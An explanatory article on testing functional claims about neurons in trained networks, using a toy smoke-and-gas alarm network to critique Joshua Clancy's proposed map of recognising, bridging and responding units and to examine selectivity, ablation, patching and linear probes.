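# Testing claims about which neurons do what in trained neural networks

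## Neurons, locations and functional claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody writes the rules the network follows, so researchers look inside it for parts with recognisable jobs. They often report findings such as that one neuron recognises French, another pushes the model towards answering in French, and a third connects the two. Joshua Clancy has drawn up a map of such roles, which has not yet been tested. A statement that assigns a job to a part is a functional claim. People can be tempted to make the same functional claim from several quite different experimental results.

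The habit of assigning functions to parts of a network comes from neuroscience, which long had two main ways of doing this for the brain. One was to study lesions. In the 1860s, Paul Broca linked his patients' loss of speech to damage in the left frontal lobe. The other was to record from single cells, as David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel did about a century later when they found cells in the cat's visual cortex that fire for edges at one particular angle. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) urges interpretability researchers to adopt the wider set of methods that grew out of such work. It also notes that biologists have mapped all the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but that the map was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour. Researchers who study artificial networks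 have an advantage because they can read and change every weight and activation. It is less clear whether that is enough, since two neuroscientists who tried methods from neuroscience on a microprocessor got a poor account of how it works.

### What a neuron computes

An artificial neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the total through a fixed function, the non-linearity:

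activation = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice for g is the rectifier, or ReLU, which turns negative totals into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0.5, the inputs 0.5 and 2 give a total of 1 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the activation is 0. If the second input is 1 instead, the total is 0.5, and so is the activation. The weights and bias determine which inputs activate the neuron. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs and compute their activations in parallel. In the simplest networks, the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next.

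The non-linearity is also the reason to look for functions in single neurons. Without it, a researcher could rotate the outputs of one layer, undo the rotation in the weights of the next, and have a network that behaves exactly as before. There would then be no more reason to assign a meaning to a single output than to any mixture of outputs. A function that acts on each number separately prevents this, because a rotation on one side of it no longer cancels a rotation on the other. For this reason, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, consider neurons more likely to be individually meaningful than the entries of a purely linear layer, though this does not guarantee that each neuron has a single function.

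### How a transformer's neurons read and write

Most of today's language models are transformers, whose neurons affect later layers through a residual stream instead of passing their activations directly to the next layer. The model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can have tens of thousands of entries in large models. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and every layer takes its input from it and adds its output back in. Each layer has attention heads, which move information from one token's stream to another's, and a feed-forward block, which contains the neurons and works on each token's stream separately.

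A neuron in this block has two lists of weights. The reading weights give the weighted sum that decides its activation. The writing weights form a vector as long as the stream itself; the model multiplies that vector by the activation and adds the product to the stream. If x is the stream and u runs over the neurons, the block adds

Σᵤ nᵤ · w_write,ᵤ  where  nᵤ = g(w_read,ᵤ · x)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This produces a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The model then converts the logits into probabilities.

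For example, if the stream is (3, 1) and a neuron has reading weights (1, −1), the neuron's weighted sum is 3 − 1 = 2, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With writing weights (0, 0.5), the neuron adds (0, 1) to the stream, making it (3, 2). If the unembedding vector for "dog" is (0, 1), the neuron has raised the score of "dog" from 1 to 2. (Real models also rescale the stream at several points, which the example ignores.) Ferrando and colleagues write the entire output of a transformer as a sum of such contributions, one for each component. The sum counts only direct contributions, but the neuron also changes the input to every later layer, and that may matter more. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for finding where a model stores facts, also applies the unembedding matrix to the stream at intermediate points to see which tokens the stream is closest to.

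Many recent models use a slightly more complicated neuron. The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families, for example, use a design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron has two sets of reading weights (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026). The model puts the first weighted sum through a smooth function similar to ReLU and multiplies the result by the second weighted sum. Because the second sum can be negative, the same neuron can add its writing vector to the stream in some contexts and subtract it in others (Gerstner and Schütze, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, 2025). A claim such as "this neuron promotes the word *review*" can therefore be true in some contexts and the opposite of the truth in others. Gerstner and Schütze also compared the reading and writing weights of neurons in 12 models and found that what a neuron detects does not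 determine what it writes. Neurons that write roughly the direction they read dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards neurons that write the opposite direction.

Elhage and colleagues note that a feed-forward block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its entries by a hundred to one, so they cannot all have a direction to themselves. Researchers therefore suspect that models store features as overlapping directions (superposition), and many researchers make claims about directions or groups of neurons instead of single neurons.

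### The form of a functional claim

A complete functional claim has four parts: unit U, at location L, does F on inputs D. People seldom state all four. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) insists on stating the function and the inputs, because an explanation of why a model copies a name in one family of prompts may not explain how it answers factual questions.

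Take an invented claim: neuron 431 in layer 12 recognises French, on encyclopaedia articles in English and French.

- Change U from one neuron to a group of forty, and the researcher has to read and alter all forty together, since the loss of any one of them may make no difference.
- Change L from layer 12 to layer 3, and she has to start again with a different neuron, because the two share a number and nothing else.
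- Change F from "recognises French" to "makes the model answer in French", and it no longer helps to watch the neuron while the model reads; she has to change the neuron and watch the output.
- Change D to include Italian novels, and she has to check whether the neuron responds to Italian too, a possibility that the encyclopaedia articles could never have exposed.

Of the four, the unit gets the least scrutiny. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey of interpretability methods, observes that authors often leave the basic causal units of a claimed mechanism undefined. *Weight Patching* (2026) treats both attention heads and single neurons as units that each add a vector to the stream, while other work uses directions that belong to no single component. Choosing any of these involves an assumption. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, give the example of Huang and colleagues (2023),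 who ablated single neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL and so assumed that a single neuron was the right unit to ablate. Lin and Liu searched ten well-known interpretability papers for a section stating the assumptions behind the causal claims and found none, though six contained a partial discussion of their assumptions. A larger audit of 30 papers also found no such section, but it relied on titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence about the full texts.

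*Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons tied to rare tokens, identifies each neuron by its layer and its index within that layer. This is enough to find the neuron's weights, but finding a particular activation also requires the token position, because a transformer runs the same neuron once for every token in the text.

The meaning of F depends mostly on its verb, and verbs like "handles" or "is responsible for" don't distinguish detecting something from acting on it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, asks whether an attention head helps to recognise a request, select a computation or produce an answer. He treats these as questions rather than as three stages in the model, since one head may contribute at several points.

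*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey of a method for finding interpretable directions, judges each piece of evidence against the exact claim and setting instead of giving each paper one overall grade. This seems right, because a paper can show convincingly what a unit responds to while showing almost nothing about what the unit does.

### Three tests

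Most of the evidence comes from three methods. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to predict a property from the network's activations, which tests whether the activations contain that information. In ablation, they replace a unit's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average, and check what the network can no longer do. In patching, they copy a unit's activation from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the output changes as if the input had changed.

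Quirke's work shows why a component's full location, including token position, matters in such tests. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, he ablated a small set of attention heads and damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times. Restoring the leading head's original activation at only the question tokens undid 82% of the damage, while restoring it at only the answer tokens undid 6%. The claim "This head matters for time arithmetic" is true but omits the more informative finding that the head does its work while the model is still processing the question.

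*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence that a network's performance on a task does not show what is inside it, so claims about its units need testing. The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked in each network for the smallest set of units that carries the answer, meaning that patching in those units' values from another run makes the output follow that run more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. Language models also varied. On a task that requires picking out the right name in a sentence, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models of the same architecture needed two, although all six were at least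 98.9% accurate. A claim about a unit in one trained network therefore can't be assumed to hold in another just because both give the right answers.

### The alarm network

It is hard to tell whether a test on a real model has succeeded, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. It helps to use a network small enough to understand completely.

The alarm network has two inputs, smoke (s) and gas (g). Each is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and all four combinations are equally likely. The first layer has four neurons. A, B and D each copy the smoke input, so A = B = D = s, and C copies the gas input, so C = g. The second layer has one neuron, T, which adds up A, B and C and takes the value 1 if the sum is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The alarm sounds when T = 1. Nothing reads D. (From here on, D by itself means this neuron and not the inputs of a functional claim.)

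| Smoke s | Gas g | A | B | C | D | A + B + C | T | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | silent |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | sounds |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | sounds |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | sounds |

The correct output is an alarm for smoke or gas, and the network gets all four cases right. T has weight 1 on A, B and C, weight 0 on D, and a bias of −1. Its non-linearity is a step function that outputs 1 for any total of zero or more.

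A, B and D could each be said to recognise smoke, since each is on exactly when there is smoke. So could A and B as a pair, since smoke affects T only through them. In a building without a gas supply, g is always 0, so T is also on exactly when there is smoke and could be said to recognise it too.

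## A proposed map of recognising, bridging and responding neurons

Neuron T in the alarm network could be named either "smoke or gas present" or "sound the alarm", since both names fit all four rows of its table. Joshua Clancy tries to decide such cases for networks in general with a map he published in a 2024 post, *What's in the box*, which he calls a personal project. The post contains no experiments. Clancy uses a few general assumptions about learning to work out which roles the parts of a trained network should have, and he leaves it to others to check whether parts of real networks have those roles.

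He calls a role a niche, by analogy with an economy in which firms specialise in whatever pays. In a network, what pays is improving the output, as judged by the loss function (the score that training tries to lower). The main niches are these:

- **Recognition.** The unit is useful because it stands for something in the network's input, such as a curve in an image.
- **Response.** The unit is useful because it stands for something in the output and alters it, as a command to walk would.
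- **Prescription.** The unit connects a recognised condition to a response. This is the bridging role.
- **Helper.** The unit makes other units' work easier without itself standing for anything in the input or output. It might reduce noise, provide a spare pathway or pass a value along unchanged.

A unit here can be anything from a few of a neuron's weights to the whole network. Clancy concedes that someone could call the bridging niche redundant, since a bridging unit is one that has both a recognition role and a response role, but he keeps the label because he finds it useful.

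### Bridging is not the same as mediation

A mediator is any unit through which a change of input reaches the output. When smoke appears in a building with no gas leak, the change reaches the alarm through A and B and then through T, so all three are mediators. Only T is a candidate for bridging, because A and B signal smoke and would be the same if T drove a sprinkler instead of an alarm.

So a unit can mediate without bridging, and showing that an effect passes through a unit does not establish the unit's role. To support a bridging claim, a researcher also has to show that the unit takes recognised conditions as input and that its output is a response. Suppose the alarm network had one more neuron, R, which copied T and drove the siren. R and T would have the same activation on every input, and both would be mediators. T would still be the better candidate for the bridge because it takes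 input from the smoke and gas neurons while R takes input only from T, a difference that a researcher could not detect from the activations alone.

### The argument for a dividing point

The centre of the post is a claim that Clancy calls the signifier divide. His reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. A part of a network is useful only if it lies on a path from input to output, picks up some condition in the input and makes a useful difference to the output.
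2. Training therefore makes parts specialise.
3. Whatever a unit represents comes from the network's input or from its output, because there is no other source.
4. So a trained network without loops has a point before which the input best describes each unit, and after which the output does.

The claim about usefulness is close to true by definition. It correctly rules out D, whose output nothing reads, but it also creates a problem for the conclusion. If every useful unit both detects a condition and makes a difference, then A and T each do both. The divide therefore can't separate units that recognise from units that respond. It can only sort them by which description is *better*, so the conclusion depends heavily on what "better" means.

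Clancy argues that duplicate units compete until one takes over the job or they drift into different jobs, and that a unit's position limits which inputs it can receive and which units can use its output. He makes an exception for copies that protect against noise. His evidence comes from Chris Olah's team, who studied a network that classifies images. They sorted most of its first-layer neurons into edge filters and colour-contrast detectors, and found more complicated patterns in later layers. This is good evidence that neurons specialise in what they recognise, but it doesn't show that any specialise in responses, and Clancy himself holds that an image classifier has no real output side.

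The claim that representations derive only from the input or the output is true in a sense that doesn't help distinguish between useful units. In a network without randomness, the input determines every activation, so every representation derives from the input. If "derives from" means "owes its usefulness to", every useful unit also derives from the output. For example, a network that adds two numbers digit by digit may have a unit that holds the carried 1. The network computes the carry from the input and needs it to produce the output, but the carry is not a digit of the input or the output.

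Even if each unit did have one better description, the units best described by their input would not necessarily all come first. Clancy expects this order because descriptions get more complicated with distance. Describing an edge neuron's effect on the final output would take a great many conditions, while its relation to an image patch is easy to state. In a network that draws images, one could describe a neuron that draws a curve by listing 60,000 input situations in which it fires, but it is far simpler to say that it draws a curve. This is plausible as a tendency. Ferrando and colleagues report a similar suggestion that early neurons in language models resemble sensory neurons and late ones resemble motor neurons.

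A tendency does not imply a dividing point. A transformer's neurons read the residual stream, so even one in the last layer can in principle react directly to a word. Clancy allows for such shortcuts by giving each pathway its own divide, but then the divides can fall at different depths, and a researcher can no longer tell from a unit's depth which side it is on. He also accepts local reversals, which he calls micro signifier divides. For example, once a network has recognised a face, a unit on the input side might use that to help the network recognise a half-hidden eye, and this unit is useful for its effect on other units. On the output side, a unit might suppress "turn left" and "turn right" after detecting that both are active, and this detection is a kind of recognition.

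Clancy also argues for the divide from reuse. Many unrelated situations call for running, and learning a separate way of running for each would be wasteful, so training should lead them all to one shared unit. If twenty situations feed that unit, a sensible programmer would name it "run" rather than list the twenty. This seems right about the name, but it doesn't show that convergence marks a response, because inputs can also converge on recognising units. A unit that fires for apples, pears and plums recognises fruit, and Clancy includes this case in his own map as the grouping niche.

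### What "best described" would have to measure

The simplest measure is agreement. A agrees with "there is smoke" on all four inputs and with "the alarm sounds" on three, so it belongs on the input side. T agrees with "the alarm sounds" on all four and with "there is smoke" on three, but it also agrees with "there is smoke or gas" on all four. So T is on the output side if descriptions can't contain "or", and tied if they can. D gets the same result as A, although D has no effect on anything.

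Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It looks less arbitrary, but it would never put a unit on the output side in a network where the input fixes every activation. In such a network, a unit shares as much information with the full input as it can share with anything, so it can't share more with the output. Across the four inputs in the example, A shares 1 bit with the pair of inputs and about 0.31 bits with the alarm. T shares about 0.81 bits with each, which is another tie.

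Clancy does appeal to information, expecting units to carry more and more of it about the input as patterns build on patterns, and less and less after the divide. Whether that holds depends on how information is measured. On average, T and a neuron that fires only when smoke and gas are both present each carry 0.81 bits about the input. A carries 1 bit, so the average shows a loss in both cases. The difference appears when we count only the moments when the neurons fire. Learning that a neuron has fired gives log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the share of inputs on which it fires. That is 2 bits for the smoke-and-gas neuron, 1 bit for A and 0.42 bits for T. Clancy's rise and fall holds on this second measure, but he would have to specify that he means this one.

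Researchers who work on real models have devised practical scores. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives one for features, the directions that a second network finds in a model's activations. For each feature, the score takes up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active, notes the most activating token in each, and checks how many of these are among the tokens whose scores the feature most directly raises:

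input score = (top activating tokens that the feature also promotes) / (all top activating tokens)

If a feature's top tokens are ten different words and it promotes six of them, it scores 0.6. The score is useful and easy to compute, but it measures agreement between what activates a feature and what the feature promotes. A feature that fired on every French word and promoted only English ones would score 0, even though "fires on French" would describe its inputs perfectly.

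Clancy seems to need a measure of how long the shortest accurate description of a unit is from the input side and from the output side, but he doesn't supply one. Such a measure requires separate fixed vocabularies for inputs and outputs, chosen before anyone looks at the unit, because a vocabulary that contains the word "danger" makes T simple to describe from the input.

### Where Clancy expects no divide

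Clancy says the divide may be a gradual transition. He expects it to be more gradual where a network maps one continuous quantity to another, as in moving a hand to meet a ball, but it may be fairly sharp in a toy robot that runs away from large moving things. The divide should lie nearer the output when the input has many more dimensions than the output, and nearer the input when the output has many more. His claim does not cover networks with loops.

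He also describes two kinds of network without a divide. In a pure classifier, the output describes the input ("cat", "dog"), so there is no separate response to represent. In the generator of a generative adversarial network, which turns random noise into images, the input has no meaning and only the output is worth representing.

These exceptions are sensible, but they make the claim harder to apply. The alarm network is arguably a classifier, since its correct output is just whether there is smoke or gas. On that reading it has no divide and T is a recognition unit. But if the same output wire runs to a siren, sounding it is an action, and T becomes a bridge even though the network hasn't changed. Language models raise the same problem on a larger scale. Training that rewards the right next token trains a classifier whose categories are tokens, while people who use the model treat the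 tokens as behaviour. Clancy's definition doesn't settle which view to take.

### Detectors, triggers and fluid structures

The other half of the map starts from measurable properties of each neuron. Clancy proposes to measure whether a neuron's inputs tend to be active together, how strongly each input affects the neuron by itself, and whether the neuron is active more or less often than its inputs are on average. He then takes the extremes of each measure and keeps four combinations of these, two of which he treats as variants of one structure.

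| Structure | Inputs are active | Effect of each input alone | Neuron's firing rate against its inputs' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | together | weak | lower |
| Trigger | separately | strong | higher |
| Fluid, first variant | together | weak | the same |
| Fluid, second variant | together | strong | the same |

A detector activates only when several inputs are present together, as a circle detector needs all the arcs of the circle. Any one of a trigger's inputs can activate it. A fluid structure never uses its non-linearity as a cut-off, so its output varies smoothly with its inputs. Clancy thinks a fluid structure is usually meaningful only as part of a group. He stresses that these are extremes and that most real neurons will fall between them.

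T mostly fits the definition of a trigger. A, B and C are each active on two of the four inputs, a rate of 1/2, and T is active on three, a rate of 3/4. This increase is characteristic of a trigger. Any one of A, B and C can also switch T on alone, so their effects are strong. It is less clear whether T meets the remaining condition. A and B are always active together, so Clancy's method would group them and test whether the group is active separately from C. The group and C are both active on one of the three inputs that activate T, but Clancy doesn't specify a threshold for deciding whether that is separate enough.

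Small changes move T to other rows of the table. If T's bias goes from −1 to −3, T needs all three inputs and becomes a detector that fires only when there is both smoke and gas, on 1/4 of inputs. A neuron's structure, like its function, also holds only for a stated range of inputs. If the bias stays at −1 but the building has no gas supply, C is never active and is not counted. A, B and T all fire at a rate of 1/2, A and B fire together, and either alone is enough to make T fire, so T is now a fluid structure with the same weights it had as a trigger.

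The table also has gaps. The three measures allow 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations, and Clancy's example reasons rule out only five of the eight he drops. He also sets aside inputs with negative weights. For example, a neuron with a weight of 1 on smoke, a weight of −1 on gas and a bias of −1 fires only for smoke without gas. It fires on 1/4 of inputs, like a detector, but gas alone can stop it from firing, so none of the rows describes it well.

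The structures do resemble units that other researchers have found useful. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits as combinations of AND, OR and ADDER gates. A detector is much like an AND gate, a trigger like an OR gate and a fluid structure roughly like an ADDER. The paper also shows that noising, which puts corrupted activations into a normal run, cannot recover a whole OR gate, and that denoising, which puts normal activations into a corrupted run, cannot recover a whole AND gate. In T, for example, if A is corrupted while there is smoke, B keeps the alarm on, so A appears to do nothing. Someone who tested Clancy's map with noising alone would therefore tend to miss the inputs of triggers, the structures that Clancy expects to mark the divide.

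A unit's structure does not determine its role. Clancy assigns triggers to at least four jobs. A trigger can make a dog's head recognisable whichever way the dog faces, group fruits, start a behaviour such as walking, or adjust how other units recognise things. Only starting a behaviour is a response in the ordinary sense. A single neuron might also do different jobs in different contexts, and Clancy allows for this by letting part of a neuron count as a unit.

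### The predictions and what would refute them

Near the end of the post, Clancy lists what he expects researchers to find in a well-trained network without loops. He doesn't say what would refute each prediction, but for most of them this is not hard to work out.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Detectors become markedly fewer at the divide. | Their share stays level or rises where the better description changes from input to output. |
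| The last cluster of triggers along each pathway marks the start of the output side. | Triggers are spread evenly, or the last cluster lies among units that the input still describes better. |
| Pathways from separate situations converge on those triggers. | Each situation has its own pathway to the same behaviour, or the triggers' inputs are mostly active together. |
| Units after those triggers represent responses better than they represent the input. | Many later units have a simpler description in terms of the input. |
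| Detectors after the divide read combinations of output decisions and suppress or add to them. | Later detectors react to patterns in the input whatever response is under way. |
| An earlier clump of triggers removes irrelevant variation, such as the direction a dog faces. | Early triggers are rare, or they combine things that later units go on to treat differently. |

Clancy also predicts that every structure occurs on both sides of the divide, which hardly any result could contradict.

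The serious problem is circularity. Clancy offers the drop in detectors and the cluster of triggers both as predictions about the divide and as ways to find it. If a researcher places the divide wherever detectors become rarer and triggers cluster, those two predictions can't fail. They can be tested only if she first locates the divide another way, by scoring descriptions from each side, and then counts the structures. The prediction about later units is the most valuable because it connects the structures to something measured independently.

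A failed prediction can also be explained away by changing the threshold at which a neuron counts as active. Clancy's measures all depend on this threshold, and he admits that he has no general rule for setting it. For ReLU neurons, "above zero" is a natural choice, but neurons with smooth non-linearities are almost never at exactly zero, so their firing rates can be nearly anything, depending on the threshold. Anyone testing the map should fix the thresholds beforehand and report whether the result holds for other reasonable ones.

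Clancy thought that the predictions could not yet be verified and would need new software, which may be too pessimistic for part of the work. A researcher can compute firing rates and joint firing rates just by running the network on many inputs and recording activations. It is harder to decide which weights within a neuron form one unit, for which Clancy has only a tentative procedure, and to find the divide without using the structures.

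### The earlier proposal about linearity

Before he drew the map, Clancy (2023) proposed a much simpler test in *Can we isolate neurons that recognize features*. He guessed that neurons that represent features respond almost linearly to their inputs, while neurons that transform data for later layers respond less linearly. He first suggested measuring R², the share of the variation in a neuron's activation that a linear fit to its inputs accounts for. A high R² would suggest that the neuron represents a feature.

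However, every standard neuron is linear up to its non-linearity, so R² reflects how rarely the non-linearity makes a difference. A ReLU neuron whose bias keeps its pre-activation above zero on every input has an R² of exactly 1, whatever its role. Lowering the bias until the neuron fires on one input in a hundred will usually reduce R² a lot, even though the weights still pick out the same pattern.

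In the alarm network, A and D both have an R² of 1, although D does nothing. T has an R² of 2/3, and so does the version of T that fires only for smoke and gas together, which is as clear a case of pattern recognition as is possible in this network. R² therefore doesn't distinguish the useful copy from the useless one, or the detector from the trigger.

Clancy recognised part of the problem, noting that neurons that merely pass information along would also look linear. He suggested identifying these neurons by their reliance on a single input. But A, B, C and D all rely on one input, so the rule would class all four as pass-along neurons. It would leave the first layer with no neuron that recognises smoke, even though A both recognises smoke and passes that information along.

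He listed five further measures, including mutual information and the entropy of a neuron's activation, which is how unpredictable the activation is. He thought low entropy would indicate a representing neuron. This conflicts with R², because A has the highest possible R² but also, since its two values are equally likely, the highest entropy a two-valued neuron can have. A dead neuron, which never fires, has zero entropy and would therefore rank as the best representing neuron by this measure.

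The only answer to Clancy's question cited three papers from Olah's group, including work on superposition. By 2024 he had in effect reversed his guess. In the later map, the typical recognising unit is the detector, which depends on its non-linearity to stay inactive until the right pattern appears, and the near-linear fluid structures do the transforming.

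## Testing for recognition with selectivity and probes

In the alarm network, A and D have the same activation on every input, but T reads A and nothing reads D. Most tests for recognition only record activations, so they must give the two neurons the same result. It therefore matters what "this neuron recognises smoke" means. The weakest reading is that the neuron's activity correlates with smoke. A stronger one is that someone can decode from the activation whether there is smoke. The strongest is that the network uses the activation as a sign of smoke.

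One of these claims can be true while another is false. T correlates with smoke, but we can't reliably decode smoke from it because it is also on when there is only gas. We can decode whether exactly one of smoke and gas is present from A and C together, although neither neuron correlates with that property. We can decode smoke perfectly from D, but the network never uses D.

### Information, use and error

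Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three criteria for saying that part of a language model represents a property. Its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information in its task, and the activations must be capable of getting the property wrong. Harding turns each criterion into an experiment with probes:

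- **Information:** a researcher can train a probe that predicts the property on new inputs.
- **Use:** the model's output gets worse when the researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while probes for other properties give much the same answers as before.
- **Misrepresentation:** on a particular input, the output gets better when she changes the activations so that probes move towards the true answer, again leaving other properties alone.

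Suppose the language model BERT wrongly treats "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects this is because its activations encode "waltzes" as a verb. She alters the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, her explanation has passed the test.

The condition about other properties guards against false positives. Suppose BERT has to choose between "wave" and "waves" in a sentence that begins "The man with the children". If an edit meant to remove information about number (singular or plural) also scrambles information about the sentence's grammatical structure, a worse answer does not show that BERT was using number. No one can check every other property, so the researcher has to pick the ones that feature in rival explanations. The researcher also has to decide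 which probes count, since nobody knows how the later layers decode the information. Harding restricts the test to probes that could plausibly resemble those layers, but leaves open exactly which ones qualify.

In the alarm network, A and B together meet all three criteria. They carry information about smoke, and setting both to 0 makes the network miss smoke when there is no gas. If steam from a kettle sets the smoke input to 1, setting both back to 0 prevents a false alarm. D also wrongly signals smoke in this case, but correcting it does not stop the alarm. A alone also fails the test for use, because B is enough to sound the alarm. The result therefore depends on whether the researcher tests one neuron or the pair.

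Philosophers disagree about the last criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) finds it redundant for that paper's purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves, and also objects that Harding defines representation relative to a task, which a general theory should avoid. Neither objection seems serious for functional claims. A functional claim already names a job and a range of inputs, and errors are useful evidence about what the job is. A neuron that fires for steam may be a poor smoke detector or a good detector of airborne particles, and correcting its response to steam shows which description fits the task.

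The vision scientists Prince, Alvarez and Konkle draw a similar distinction in *Representation with a capital ‘R’*. They use a small "r" for information that a system merely encodes and a capital "R" for information that it also uses. For example, researchers can tell from activity across face-selective neurons whether someone is looking at a house or a chair. If that activity contributes nothing to recognising houses and chairs, it represents them only with a small "r".

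Prince and his co-authors also tested whether a linear model that predicts well shows which units a network relies on. They fitted two such models to predict activity in one person's fusiform face area, a face-selective brain region, from the units of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier. One model could give any unit a positive or negative weight, while the other had to use few units and only positive weights. The two models predicted new responses about equally well. The researchers then silenced the 1% of AlexNet units with the largest weights in each model and recorded which of 1,000 image categories AlexNet recognized less well. The two patterns of impairment had a correlation of only 0.149. This is a small demonstration, but the same problem should apply to probes, because two equally accurate probes can put their largest weights on different units. A large weight in a probe is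 therefore poor evidence that the network relies on that unit.

### Class selectivity

The simplest way to look for recognition is to compare a unit's average activation across classes of input, such as cats, dogs and lorries. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

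Here μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and a unit that responds to only one class scores 1. A "cat neuron" with an average activation of 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

With "smoke" and "no smoke" as the classes, A, B and D score 1, T scores (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 1/3, and C scores 0. With "alarm" and "silence" as the classes, all five neurons score 1 because none is ever active in silence. A scores 1 even though it is inactive in a third of the alarms, because the formula does not require a neuron to respond to every member of its class.

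A less selective unit can also carry more information about the class. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is on for exactly one class has a selectivity of 1 and carries 0.47 bits, while a unit that is on for exactly five has a selectivity of 0.38 and carries 1 bit. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this imperfection in their measure, so they repeated their analysis with mutual information and got similar results.

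To test whether selective units matter more to a network, they trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer network on the CIFAR-10 set of small photographs and a 50-layer network on the much larger ImageNet. They then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the network's loss on test images rose. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less, though nearly all of this correlation came from the early layers. In the ImageNet network, removing selective units was no more harmful than removing others. Morcos and Barrett (2018), in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, told a general audience that "cat neurons" are no more important than confusing ones.

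This was a useful warning, but it is weaker evidence against recognition than it seems, because Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole classes rather than simpler features. An edge detector in an early layer responds to edges in both cats and lorries, so it has low class selectivity even though it recognises edges well.

Removing units one at a time also hides the importance of anything the network stores more than once. In the alarm network's first layer, A, B and D have a selectivity of 1 for smoke, and removing any one of them does no harm. C has a selectivity of 0, and removing it makes the network miss gas leaks. The correlation between selectivity and damage is exactly −1, even though the network needs at least one neuron that recognises smoke.

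Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing how networks learn. They added a term to the loss function:

loss = classification loss − α × (average selectivity of the units)

A positive α rewards selective units during training and a negative α penalises them. The researchers trained 20 networks at each setting. For an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs, the results included these:

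| Setting | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| α = −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| α = −3 | 0.12 | about the same as ordinary training |

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at α = 5. On CIFAR-10, they cut the average selectivity of a 20-layer network by a factor of about 20 and lost only about 2% in accuracy. To check whether selectivity had merely shifted from single units to combinations of units, they searched for the most selective linear combinations and found that these had become less selective too.

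Facebook AI's *Easy-to-interpret neurons may hinder learning in deep neural networks* (2020) compares selective neurons to a car's exhaust, which varies with the car's speed but does not propel it. Its experiments show that a network can learn to classify images without many selective units. This doesn't quite support the comparison, because an ordinarily trained network may still depend on the selective units it has. Earlier work by Zhou and colleagues (2018), which Leavitt and Morcos describe, found that removing class-selective units lowered accuracy on particular classes, though not always on the class a unit preferred, and that gains on other classes often hid the loss. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that these neurons appear early in training and that removing them then does more damage than removing them later. All of these results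 come from image classifiers, and they mainly show that a neuron's high selectivity score is not evidence that the network uses it.

### Training a linear probe

A probe can read many units at once, and it learns for itself how to combine them. A linear probe for a yes-or-no property works like a single artificial neuron:

p = σ(w · h + b)

The vector h holds the network's activations, w and b are the probe's weights and bias, and σ converts w·h + b into a probability p between 0 and 1 that the property is present. The researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and stores the activations. She then adjusts w and b, but never the network's weights, to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p when the property is present and −log(1 − p) when it is absent. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on inputs she left out of training.

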